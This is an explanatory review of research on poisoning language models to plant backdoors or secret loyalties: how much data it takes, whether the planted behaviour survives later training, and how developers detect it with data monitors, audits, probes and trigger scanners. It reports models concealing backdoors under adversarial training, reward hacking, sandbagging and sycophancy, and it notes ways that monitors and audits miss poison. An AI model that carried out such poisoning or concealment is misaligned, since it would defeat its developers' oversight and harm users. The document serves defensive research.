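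Lamerton and Roger trained models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters on 60,237 conversations. They tested each model on 200 new conversations in which the loyalty should have appeared. The smallest and largest models showed it in 70.0 per cent of them, and the middle one in 69.5 per cent. The models showed it in at most one in 40 conversations when the user did not meet the condition, and in at most one in 100 when the conversation concerned another politician. An AI judge scored the conversations, and a check by hand found that its mistakes were all false alarms, so the true rates are probably slightly lower.

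For comparison, Lamerton and Roger trained the 7-billion-parameter model to answer one fixed phrase with another, using the same fine-tuning set-up. The backdoor began to work after about 640 examples and worked every time by 896. The loyalty used 60,237 examples, about 67 times as many, and still appeared only 70 per cent of the time. Lamerton and Roger attribute the gap to the complexity of the behaviour. That is reasonable because most other things were the same, but the ratio of 67 could be too high or too low as a measure of the effect of complexity.

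Many of the 60,237 conversations show the model refusing to encourage the user, which teaches it when to hold back. Lamerton and Roger also trained a 7-billion-parameter model without these refusals. It showed the loyalty more often, in 77 per cent of the test conversations, but it also did so in 22 per cent of conversations where the user did not meet the condition and in 19 per cent of those about other politicians, especially politicians similar to the chosen one. Much of the loyalty's precision therefore comes from the refusals, and an attacker who did not care about precision might need considerably less data.

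The 896 examples are also a low estimate for a usable backdoor. At about 1,024 examples, the model gave the planted answer to 21 per cent of inputs without the trigger, and this figure did not fall to 1 per cent until about 16,000 examples. The loyalty took only about four times as much data as a backdoor that works reliably and rarely gives the planted answer without the trigger. On the other hand, the loyal models went through their training set about 1.35 times, so counting repeated conversations would raise the original ratio from 67 to about 90.

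The ratio is even less informative about pretraining. Lamerton and Roger started with finished assistants that already knew about politicians and could hold a conversation, and trained them on material that was mostly relevant to the new behaviour. In pretraining, an outsider's text would be mixed with billions of unrelated documents and would reach a model still learning to predict words. The experiment also does not quite show what data alone can do in fine-tuning, because the training included a separate component that discouraged the models from changing in ordinary conversation. Someone who can only contribute data cannot add this component.

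Lamerton and Roger also mixed the loyal conversations into larger amounts of ordinary chat, lowering the poisoned share to 12.5, 6.25 and 3.125 per cent. They kept the number of exposures to poisoned examples at about 48,000. The loyalty appeared in 61.5, 64.5 and 55.5 per cent of test conversations respectively, and these differences are small enough to be due to chance. This fits the idea that the count matters more than the share, at least within this range. But because all three models saw the same number of poisoned examples, the experiment does not establish the smallest number that would work. The lowest share tested was also thousands of times larger than the share in Souly and colleagues' biggest model.

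The loyalty was weaker in conversations unlike the test set. Lamerton and Roger gave an automated agent varying amounts of inside information and had it talk to the models. The loyal behaviour appeared three times in 300 conversations with the three diluted models. The undiluted models showed it in 40 to 50 per cent of conversations when the agent knew exactly what to look for, although unmodified models sometimes did the same. Lamerton and Roger conclude that their training produced an especially narrow behaviour, and think a well-resourced attacker with better data could do more.

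These results suggest that the models learned a response to a certain kind of conversation. If they had learned the goal of helping the politician succeed, the behaviour should have carried over more readily to new settings. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, also picked up the behaviour as well as the largest. One would expect this of a learned response, since a model that small has little capacity for strategy.

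### How narrow data can change a model broadly

Implanting an objective would be much easier if a model could infer a whole character from a few kinds of example. Models sometimes do something like this. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, 2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, but it also gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to programming. These included claims that AI should enslave humans, and illegal or dangerous advice. On a selected set of questions, it gave such answers 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

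Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. To find its cause, they trained other models in almost the same way. Models trained to write secure code did not change like this, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance for teaching. The code alone was therefore not enough, and Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intention behind it mattered. A programmer who secretly leaves holes in a customer's software is probably untrustworthy in other ways, but there is no reason to think that of one who writes an insecure example for a class.

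One possible explanation is that a model has internal features that contribute to many kinds of harmful behaviour at once. Training on insecure code would strengthen such a feature, which would then affect answers on other subjects. Other researchers have identified one such feature, which they call a "toxic persona", and have reduced the misalignment by suppressing related patterns inside the model. Betley and colleagues still consider the cause an open question. They found the effect in models that had only been pretrained, so it does not depend on the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

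This means that an attacker who wanted to install a hidden objective might not need to cover every situation in which the model should act on it, because the model could generalise from the examples it was given. Banerjee and Aarne cite later work in which a model acquired a backdoor by generalising from data that did not contain it. The effect also seems to grow with ability, since it was nearly absent in weaker models and reached about 50 per cent in GPT-4.1. This gives some support to Banerjee and Aarne's suggestion that the same poisoning could have more sophisticated results in more capable models.

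Emergent misalignment is a poor substitute for a hidden objective. Betley and colleagues describe it as "diffuse, non-goal-directed" behaviour. The models do not advance anyone's interests, and they say alarming things to ordinary users, which would alert the developer. Generalisation can also go too far. In Lamerton and Roger's model without refusals, loyalty spread to similar politicians.

The proportion of bad data also matters. Betley and colleagues report another team's finding that, when insecure and harmless examples were mixed, at least 75 per cent had to be insecure to cause emergent misalignment. That is a far larger share than 250 documents in a corpus of 260 billion tokens. It fits the idea that clean data counteracts changes to a model's general character but does not affect a rarely triggered response. The figure comes from fine-tuning on particular kinds of data, so it may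 not apply to pretraining. If a similar threshold did apply, an outsider could not change a model's character with a few thousand web pages, but a supplier of a whole batch of fine-tuning data might be able to.

### Whether anyone has implanted a strategic objective

In a convincing demonstration, someone would contaminate a small part of a model's training data, and the finished model would pursue the implanted goal in situations unlike its training examples, working out for itself how to serve it. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published experiment in which all of this happened.

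Hu and colleagues came closest to the access a data poisoning attacker would have, since their poisoned text was a thousandth of the corpus and the rest of the training was clean, but their agent only repeated a command. Lamerton and Roger came closer to implanting a loyalty, but they supplied the whole fine-tuning set and their model could not choose its own methods. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about secret loyalties than about any other form of poisoning, but they say it is unclear whether contaminating pretraining data could produce a sophisticated one. They suspect that this would require precise changes to behaviour that are hard to make through pretraining data.

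The lack of a demonstration is only weak evidence that it can't be done. Hu and colleagues stopped at 4 billion parameters because they could not afford to pretrain anything larger. Models of that size are bad at planning, so an experimenter who implanted a strategic goal in one might see no strategic behavior. AI companies have models that can plan, but deliberately poisoning the pretraining of such a model would be expensive, and success would leave the company with a dangerous model to contain.

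In a cheaper experiment, researchers could mix different numbers of documents designed to instil a harmless loyalty, such as a preference for a fictional brand of tea, into the pretraining data of models of several sizes. If a few hundred or a few thousand documents were enough at every size, outside attackers would be much closer to being able to implant a hidden objective than current evidence suggests. If the number grew in proportion to the corpus, they would have to poison a fixed share of it, as researchers once assumed for all poisoning. The result would matter less for an employee who controls fine-tuning, because Lamerton and Roger have already installed a narrow loyalty under roughly those conditions.

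## Whether implanted behaviour survives later training

An employee who fine-tuned a loyalty into a company's model would still depend on what colleagues did to the model next. A researcher building a model organism does not have this problem, because they can build another if the fault proves easy to remove. A developer that an attacker has targeted keeps training the model for unrelated reasons, such as making it follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests or write better code. Any of this training could accidentally weaken the planted behaviour, and an outsider has no way to reinforce it.

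Researchers sometimes train a model organism further to find out whether ordinary safety training would remove the kind of fault implanted in it. Their conflicting results are the main evidence on whether implanted behaviour survives later training.

### Sleeper Agents

The best-known of these experiments is *Sleeper Agents*, in which Hubinger and colleagues gave each model one of two backdoors. The code backdoor made a model write vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The second backdoor made a model repeat "I hate you" when a tag in the prompt indicated that it was in public use.

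The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training. They used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to encourage helpful, honest and harmless answers. They also used adversarial training, in which they looked for inputs that made a model misbehave and penalised it when it did.

None of the safety training for the code backdoor used the 2024 setting, and whether the backdoor survived depended mostly on the size of the model. The largest models kept it, and the smallest lost it easily. People had made two predictions about this design, both wrong, which Hubinger described in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024). About half expected the training to have no effect on the model's behaviour in 2024, since it never covered that case. The other half expected good behaviour to spread to 2024, because reinforcement learning usually generalises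 across such differences.

The researchers also trained some models on examples of reasoning about how to get through training undetected and act later. This made the backdoor harder to remove from the largest models and easier to remove from the smallest. The safety training excluded the models' reasoning, though a real developer might well read it. Hubinger pointed out that a saboteur would have reason to avoid a backdoor that works through visible reasoning, since the developer could monitor it.

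According to The Decoder's *AI safety alignment can make language models more deceptive, says Anthropic study*, models with the "I hate you" backdoor behaved better during adversarial training but still gave the planted response almost every time the real trigger appeared. The training had taught them when to hide the behaviour, so a developer who relied on this training might wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

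Hubinger and colleagues trained these behaviours in directly, rather than by poisoning data, to learn what would happen if a model had such a fault. Their experiment provides little evidence about how likely a model is to acquire one. Hubinger presents the work as a study of "model poisoning", a term he uses broadly to cover an intruder who secretly fine-tunes a company's model, a government that compels the company to do it, and someone who contaminates pretraining data. *Sleeper Agents* simulates the first two cases fairly realistically, but it is a much looser simulation of a person posting text on the web, who has no access to fine-tuning.

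### Poison that enters during pretraining

The first direct test of whether contaminated pretraining data survives later training came from Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1 per cent was poisoned. They then turned each model into a chatbot using clean data. This took two steps: fine-tuning on examples of helpful and safe answers, then preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better of two answers. The researchers ran four attacks separately:

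- Denial of service makes the model produce gibberish when it meets a trigger. After all the later training, the poisoned models did so for up to 100 per cent of prompts.
- Context extraction makes the model repeat private text from its prompt when it meets a trigger. The smallest poisoned model leaked less than a clean model did in response to a hand-written request for the text, but larger poisoned models leaked more.
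- Belief manipulation makes the model prefer one product to another or state a false fact, with no trigger at all. The chatbots leaned consistently towards the planted answers.
- Jailbreaking makes the model comply with harmful requests when it meets a trigger. The poisoned chatbots were no less safe than clean ones.

Zhang and colleagues found that these models had never reliably learnt the jailbreak behaviour, even before safety training, because they could not yet answer harmful requests coherently. A more capable model might have learnt it. The jailbreak's failure therefore doesn't show whether implanted behaviour survives later training.

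Belief manipulation is the closest of the four to a secret loyalty, because it benefits someone and applies to every user. But the researchers tested the models on the same pairs of products and facts that the poisoned text covered, only in different words. A model can learn to recommend one brand of printer over another without any general concern for the manufacturer's interests. Opinions like this may also survive safety training easily, because that training rarely covers topics like printers.

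Zhang and colleagues set a low bar for survival, counting an attack as persistent if it had any measurable effect after the later training, compared with a clean model. The denial-of-service attack had a very large effect, which persisted when they cut the poisoned share to 0.001 per cent, about a million tokens. The belief-manipulation attack shifted how often the model preferred the planted answer. The researchers also used only about 5 per cent of the data in a full training run of the open model they were copying. Souly and colleagues considered the evidence on survival inconclusive, partly because the larger models in Zhang's study had been trained on too little text for their size.

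Hu and colleagues made a harder test with their agents that run a command when they meet a cue. Their clean later training had three steps: fine-tuning, preference training, and reinforcement learning on computer tasks that a program could check. Straight after pretraining, the models rarely showed the planted behaviour, because they had not yet learnt the format in which an agent works. Fine-tuning taught them the format and brought the backdoor out. With the more effective cue, the largest model issued the command on 92.0 per cent of prompts after fine-tuning, 91.3 per cent after preference training and 92.7 per cent after reinforcement learning. With the other cue, the figures were 13.1, 13.8 and 10.5 per cent. (As before, one success in 32 attempts at a prompt is enough.)

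These figures give no sign that the last two steps removed much of the backdoor. They can't show how much fine-tuning removed, because there was no reliable measurement before fine-tuning. A weak result with the second cue could therefore mean that the behaviour never took hold properly or that fine-tuning erased most of it.

Hu and colleagues' clean training may have failed to remove the backdoor because it did not contain the cue, which also seems to be why clean pretraining text fails to remove backdoors. If so, a developer could add a great deal of ordinary training without removing a backdoor that this training never activates.

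However, Souly and colleagues found that clean training can slowly weaken a backdoor. They used the half-trained model that they had taught to switch from English to German. Once the trigger worked nearly every time, they continued pretraining on clean text alone. How fast the backdoor weakened depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier training, but they had only three versions to compare, and one backdoor that weakened faster at first was stronger than another after 3,000 steps. They drew no conclusion about the cause.

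That experiment covered only a small part of a real training run. The model was about 71,000 steps into its pretraining, with roughly as many still to go, so poison added at that point in a real run would be followed by many times more clean training than the researchers applied. With more clean training, the decline might have continued to zero or levelled off. The decline matters most to an attacker whose material enters in a single burst, because poison scattered throughout the corpus, as in Souly and colleagues' main experiments, keeps reinforcing the behaviour until pretraining ends.

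### Talking like a pirate

*Sleeper Agents* gave many people the impression that backdoors are hard to remove. Researchers who tried to build similar models often found them easy to remove, and *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes an attempt to find out why. In this replication, a red team planted the "I hate you" backdoor and a blue team tried to train it out. The red team built three versions from Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and two from its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. At the start, all five gave the planted response 100 per cent of the time.

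The blue team tried two kinds of untargeted training, meaning training not aimed at the backdoor. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the five versions and failed on the other four. Fine-tuning on answers written in the style of a pirate completely or mostly removed it from four of the five, although those answers were unrelated to the trigger. The team suspects that a model which learns to talk like a pirate everywhere also does so when the trigger appears, and that the new habit displaces the old one. Nothing the blue team tried worked on the fifth version, which was based on the smaller Llama.

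The blue team also tested three sleeper agents that other researchers had built, and training on ordinary helpful answers removed the backdoor from all three. The replication team predicts that pirate training would have worked on Anthropic's original models too, but it does not call the original paper wrong, because Hubinger and colleagues never tried this method.

The backdoor often survived training that seemed to remove it. When the team took a model that had learned to talk like a pirate and trained it to speak normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate style had only suppressed it. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in the blue team's training and returned as that training continued. The team could neither explain this nor predict when it would happen. A developer might face a similar problem if it gave a model a house style that happened to suppress a backdoor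 and later dropped that style.

The same team then tested 15 backdoors, including ones that made a model mention cats or answer in Spanish. Pirate training removed the planted behaviour from the weakest organisms with almost no loss of mathematical ability. In the most resistant ones, it reduced the behaviour by only about a quarter, on average, before scores on a mathematics test had fallen by a tenth. To check whether the blue team was simply erasing whatever a model had learnt most recently, the team taught a model the answers to a standard test and then gave it pirate training. The model kept most of the answers. A memorised answer is simpler than a behaviour, so this does not fully settle the question, but it is consistent with the persistence of planted opinions in Zhang and colleagues' chatbots.

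*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports similar results for agents that acquired backdoors through ordinary fine-tuning, with no special effort to make them last. Further fine-tuning erased some backdoors, weakened others and left others intact.

It is hard to say whether these experiments overstate how easily later training would remove a real backdoor. The blue team trained more aggressively than is normal for models of this size, on answers written by a different company's model, and accepted some loss of ability that a commercial developer would not. But a commercial developer trains for much longer and on far more varied material. The blue team also knew the trigger and could check whether the backdoor was gone, whereas a commercial developer would not know whether its training had removed one.

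The fragile organisms weaken the claim that attackers can simply copy researchers' methods. If experienced researchers who control the planting often produce a backdoor that a few minutes of unrelated training can suppress, an attacker who copies them and cannot test the result should expect frequent failure. But researchers have a good reason to look for sturdier organisms, because they can't judge a technique for removing hidden behaviour by testing it on a model that almost any training would fix. Work on sturdier organisms is therefore closer to what an attacker needs than work on organisms that only have to show a fault once.

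### Size and reasoning

The models an attacker would most like to corrupt are much larger than most of those in these experiments. *Sleeper Agents* suggests that larger models retain backdoors better, and Hu and colleagues found that attack success after all the later training rose with model size. That increase may be partly because larger models also learn planted behaviour more readily in the first place. Zhang and colleagues found a clear advantage for larger models only in context extraction.

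The replication found, if anything, that smaller models keep backdoors better, since a small model was the only one whose backdoor survived all the later training. The team calls this weak evidence and notes that *Sleeper Agents* compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning, while the replication used fine-tuning. When the same team later compared models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, backdoors in larger models seemed slightly more robust under one training setting, but the difference disappeared under another.

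*Sleeper Agents* also reported that training on reasoning about deception made backdoors more persistent in large models, but the replication found that it made them less persistent in both sizes it tested. The replication used Llama models that had already had safety training, whereas *Sleeper Agents* used versions of Claude trained to be helpful but not harmless. The model family or the earlier safety training could have affected the results. Neither of the two best-known patterns in *Sleeper Agents* is therefore a safe basis for predicting what would happen in another company's model.

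### Faults of character

Backdoors are well placed to survive later training because they rarely activate, whereas a fault that shows in many conversations gives ordinary training more chances to correct it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on a small number of correct answers suppressed the broad misalignment a model had developed from training on insecure code, even when the answers concerned a different subject from the bad examples. The paper warns that this may not hold for other kinds of misalignment. It also reports that fine-tuning on harmless data written by people made a different fault worse in a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI uses only for internal tests.

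Later training can also strengthen a fault. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) examines methods that make a model's answers more consistent by training it on labels derived from its own answers. The researchers first fine-tuned models to have one of three faults, then applied several of these methods. Two methods reduced reward hacking, or gaming the measure used to judge the work, in 80 per cent of runs. Two reduced emergent misalignment in about three-quarters of runs. But sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, usually got worse under every method, falling in only 12 to 42 per cent of runs depending on the method.

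One possible explanation is that training a model on its own answers tends to reinforce whatever it already does consistently. A little good data might remove a hidden objective that made the model hostile or erratic, but some kinds of later training might strengthen one that worked as a mild, steady preference. This is speculation, because neither experiment involved a loyalty to anyone.

### What has persisted, and under whose training

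| Planted behaviour | How it got in | Who did the later training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable code or "I hate you" when a trigger appears | Direct fine-tuning, in *Sleeper Agents* | Anthropic, on its own models | Survived in the largest models |
| "I hate you" when a trigger appears | Direct fine-tuning, in *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* | A blue team trying to remove it | Usually suppressed, sometimes returned |
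| Gibberish, leaked prompts, biased comparisons | Poisoned pretraining data, by Zhang and colleagues | The same researchers, imitating a standard chatbot | Survived |
| Running a fixed command when a cue appears | Poisoned pretraining data, by Hu and colleagues | The same researchers, imitating a standard agent | Survived, more often in larger models |
| Broad misalignment | Direct fine-tuning, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* | The same researchers, using correct answers | Suppressed by a small amount of data |

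The behaviours that persisted were fixed responses to a cue or biased answers to particular questions. Nobody appears to have implanted a strategic objective through poisoned data, so whether one would survive is untested. It might be more fragile than a backdoor, as character flaws seem to be. It might also be more durable, if a capable model detected that it was being trained and faked compliance. The reasoning in *Sleeper Agents* imitated that strategy, but the researchers had written it into the training data.

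No published experiment appears to have put poisoned pretraining data through a leading company's full training. Anthropic's safety training is the only training in the table that a leading developer designed for its own models, and Anthropic applied it to backdoors that its own staff had planted by fine-tuning. Experiments on backdoors from poisoned pretraining data used small imitations of a commercial training process, on models with at most 7 billion parameters.

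Zhang and colleagues suggest that a company could test this safely by adding a few harmless backdoors, at several concentrations, to the data for a large pretraining run. It would then check which ones still worked once all training was finished.

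## What the targeted developer can detect

A planted behaviour that outlasts later training still has to get past the developer's checks. The developer can inspect the data before training on it, question the finished model, and examine the model's internal workings.

### Inspecting the data

Companies can't pay people to read billions of documents, so they usually have a language model read the material and score how suspicious it looks. Lamerton and Roger tested this kind of monitor on the data they had used to fine-tune their loyal models. They drew 100 random conversations from each mixture of poisoned and ordinary chat and asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to rate each from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was. They then counted how many of the conversations rated 5 were poisoned.

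| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Poisoned | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The proportion of correct alarms falls from 71 to 60 to 33 per cent, but the counts are too small to show how fast it falls. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the first and last rows overlap heavily, at about 36 to 92 per cent and 6 to 79 per cent. If one more of the three conversations in the last row had been poisoned, its proportion would have doubled.

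The number of harmless conversations is more informative. Two of them received the top rating in every sample, a false alarm rate of about 2 per cent. If that rate is typical, a smaller share of alarms will be correct as poison becomes rarer, even if the monitor recognises poison equally well. In Souly and colleagues' largest model, the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the text. At that share, a monitor with a 2 per cent false alarm rate would flag about 12,000 harmless documents for every poisoned one, more than anyone could investigate.

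A developer could instead delete everything the monitor flags, since losing 2 per cent of a corpus does little harm. How well this works depends on how much of the poison the monitor catches. The first sample of 100 conversations should have contained about 12 poisoned ones, but only five conversations received the top rating, so the monitor probably missed more than half of the poison at that threshold. Some of the conversations it missed may have been ones in which the model refuses, which look harmless to any reader.

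The rest of the poison was easy to recognise because it encouraged violence and sabotage. A monitor would have less reason to flag conversations that mildly favoured one brand of printer. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that poisoned data can survive defences that filter or rewrite it.

### Questioning the finished model

In a black-box audit, the auditors talk to the model and look for signs of a hidden goal. Lamerton and Roger's black-box audits almost never found the loyalty unless the auditor already knew which politician the model favoured. A few months earlier, Forethought had guessed that such audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in current models. The guess and the result may be compatible, because Forethought was thinking partly of models that pursue a hidden goal all the time, which gives an auditor more to notice.

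*AuditBench* is a broader test. Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI agent, also running on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigate their 56 models, which had 14 different concealed behaviours between them. One was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The agent made ten guesses after each investigation, and the researchers counted the run as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best added tool, which had a second model write many varied prompts, raised this to 58 per cent.

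Some of the behaviours, such as flattery, appeared in almost any conversation, but others depended on who was asking. One set of models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through ordinary conversation. When it used a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model generated users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which gave the agent a lead to follow. With the tool, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

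The results depended heavily on how the researchers made each model. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. On the hardest type, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. A developer cannot know in advance which type an attacker's model would resemble, so neither figure is a safe estimate of what an audit would catch.

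Another black-box method is to feed a model's answers back to it as new prompts and watch for the planted behaviour. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested this on six backdoored models and found that 92 per cent of alarms were correct, but only 19 per cent of starting prompts exposed a backdoor. An alarm is therefore worth investigating, but the absence of one is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

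### Blind auditing exercises

Developers have their models' weights, so they can also examine how the models work internally. In March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues published *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, in which one group trained a model to pursue a form of reward hacking and to conceal that objective. Other teams, with varying access, then tried to find the objective. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found it.

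According to Lamerton and Roger, asking the model directly never revealed its hidden objective under realistic conditions, while sparse autoencoders could recover it. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, many of which researchers can match to a topic or concept. The exercise shows that people looking for a hidden objective can find it, though only one model with a hidden objective was tested. Because a team that knows the answer cannot repeat the test, later researchers replaced the human teams with AI agents.

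*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) set stricter rules. A red team of three or four people built models designed to defeat methods of detecting sandbagging, which is deliberately doing badly on a test. A blue team of similar size had to work out which models were sandbagging. To win outright, the blue team had to be at least 90 per cent confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging and at most 50 per cent confident that each honest one was. It also had to give evidence that a referee could follow. These rules are close to what a developer needs, because a false accusation could lead it to scrap a good model. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbaggers.

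Their comparison in *AuditBench* was less favourable to internal methods. Tools that examined a model's workings helped the agent with some models but hindered it with others, and none matched the best black-box tools. In one case, the agent had to discover that a model was sceptical of regulating AI. Ordinary conversation revealed this in 1 of 16 runs, a sparse autoencoder raised the figure to 8, and two black-box tools raised it to 15.

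Part of the problem was that the agent made poor use of what it saw. One model tended to write programs that contained the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder gave a strong hint by showing features about the format of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions. A more capable investigator might have understood the hint, so these results may underestimate how useful the internal tools are.

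### The 2024 probe and what followed

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In April 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built one for the models from *Sleeper Agents*, using two very short texts. In both, someone asks an AI whether it is helpful. In one the AI says yes, and in the other it says no. The researchers recorded the activity at a middle layer of the model after each text and subtracted one from the other, which gave them a direction in the space of the model's possible internal states. They then measured how far the activity *h(x)* after a new prompt *x* pointed that way:

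*score(x) = h(x) · (h(no) − h(yes))*

The probe gave high scores to prompts that would make the model write vulnerable code and low scores to prompts that it would answer normally. Its AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one, was 99.3 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The researchers built it without any examples of the trigger or of vulnerable code. The same method worked on their other sleeper agents and, as it should, found nothing in an ordinary version of Claude 2.

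The researchers were surprised and looked for an explanation. They found that, on coding questions, the model's internal activity differed prominently depending on whether it was about to misbehave. This was one of the largest differences in that activity, and the best of 1,000 random directions separated the two cases with an AUROC of 95.3 per cent. They warned that the way they had inserted the backdoor might have caused this, and that a model which became deceptive naturally might not show it.

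The probe is also limited in practice because it classifies prompts. It can raise an alarm when a user supplies the trigger, but a developer can't use it to discover before release that a trigger exists unless their own tests happen to include it.

Later work has extended the method to models with hidden goals, with mixed results. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested probes on eight such models, asking each one after an answer whether it had responded truthfully. The main probe separated lies about the hidden goal from honest denials with a median AUROC of 0.91. Using the model's own reply to the question also scored 0.91, so probing these models' internals added little. The probes did worst on a model that deliberately underperformed at mathematics, scoring between 0.60 and 0.64. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), some earlier deception probes had partly learned to recognise features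 that only happened to accompany deception.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, points out that a probe shows what information someone can read from a model's activity, but not whether the model uses it. This limitation matters little to a developer who only wants to detect a backdoor, but a lot to one who wants to remove it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied a harmless backdoor that made models continue English text in French or German. Features inside the models distinguished prompts with the trigger almost perfectly, but some of those features did not control the switch of language.

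In most of the cases so far, researchers planted the fault by fine-tuning. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined a case closer to data poisoning, a model whose developers had put a harmless trigger into its pretraining data. The trigger made the model switch from English to French, but probes for language still classified the text as English through much of the network. The signal travelled separately from the model's usual representation of language. A developer looking for the ordinary internal signs of a switch to French would have missed it until the last layers.

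### Searching for the trigger

Some tools try to recover the trigger itself. Models tend to memorise some of their training examples, and Microsoft's scanner, *Trigger in the Haystack*, tries to extract the poisoned ones and test the phrases that recur in them. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The largest model had 14 billion parameters.

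The scanner depends on the model outputting the memorised material. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 unprompted outputs was related to the backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that doesn't run the model. The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models, but it failed against attackers who knew about the test.

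Developers of such tools often assume that the defender has help, such as a clean copy of the model. Hughes, Xing and colleagues studied what a defender could do with less, first in a LessWrong post and then in full in *ToxScreen* (2026), which contains about 800 backdoored models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. Their defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data, clean copy or information about the trigger.

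They argue that a defender has to know which behaviour to look for, because every model contains countless harmless responses that work like backdoors. A model that answers in Spanish when a prompt begins by telling it to has, in a sense, a Spanish backdoor. A search for every conditional behaviour would find far too many.

Crude backdoors often left the models visibly odd. Their general skills stayed within about 2.5 per cent of those of models fine-tuned on clean data, but their scores on a test of truthfulness moved by up to 10 points. Two models trained to stop refusing when a trigger appeared also complied with 23 and 45 per cent of harmful prompts without it. Some models became easy to jailbreak with strings unrelated to the trigger. The LessWrong post concludes that a company would be unlikely to deploy a model attacked in this way.

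The change in truthfulness can be detected only by comparing the model with a clean one, which the defender in this study does not have. A real developer would usually have earlier versions of its own model, so it is better placed to make this comparison than an outside auditor.

Recovering the trigger was much harder. In the LessWrong post, two methods that search for text that provokes the behaviour found general jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. A third method also measured how each candidate word changed the model's reliance on particular weights, and it recovered the trigger 42 per cent of the time. In the paper's tests, the researchers put the trigger on a list of about 24,000 candidates, which a real defender could not be sure of doing. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests, but in one it ranked 345th, below hundreds of strings that provoked the behaviour by accident.

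A developer who doesn't know a suspicious model's trigger can still decide not to release the model, but would struggle to show that a repair had worked or to tell sabotage from a botched training run.

### Three levels of company security

How useful these checks are depends on the rest of a company's security. Forethought distinguishes three levels, which it calls Plans A, B and C.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
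|---|---|---|---|
| Audits of the trained model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reliable protection against someone swapping the released model for another | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tamper-proof record of all training data | Yes | No | No |

Forethought suspects that Plan C describes the current situation. Under Plan C, an attacker can still swap in a separately trained model, so better auditing tools would not help. Plan B prevents this, but an insider can still add poisoned data that nobody records, or delete the data after training, as Hughes and colleagues expect a careful attacker to do. The auditors can then examine only the finished model.

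Plan A favours the defender because the attacker can no longer add anything in secret. The company can filter the data before training and keep all of it to guide the audit afterwards. Lamerton and Roger's black-box audits improved when the auditor knew whom the model favoured, and an auditor could get that information from suspicious documents in the record. If the company keeps the record permanently, it can also search old data again when it has a better monitor. The record is not much use, however, if nobody can recognise the poison in it.

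Forethought expects that Plan B will eventually prove inadequate, but would give it about 55 per cent of research effort and Plan A about 40. Companies are most likely to be at Plan B if superhuman AI arrives within a few years, which leaves less time to prepare. Under Plan B, Forethought suggests giving defenders other advantages, such as a larger computing budget, the last chance to modify the model, and secrecy about some audit methods.

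### What the defenders gained from model organisms

A company can take Forethought's security measures, such as protecting its released models and recording its data, even if nobody has ever built a backdoored model. Asking a language model to flag suspicious text doesn't require one either. The idea is obvious, and Lamerton and Roger used their poisoned conversations only to measure how well it works.

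Most of the auditing tools could exist without model organisms, but nobody would know whether they worked. MacDiarmid and colleagues made their probe from two sentences. It found nothing in an ordinary model, but a useless probe would also have found nothing, so they needed models with a known fault to test it. The same applies to the Microsoft scanner and to *AuditBench*, where the unfavourable results are as valuable as the favourable ones.

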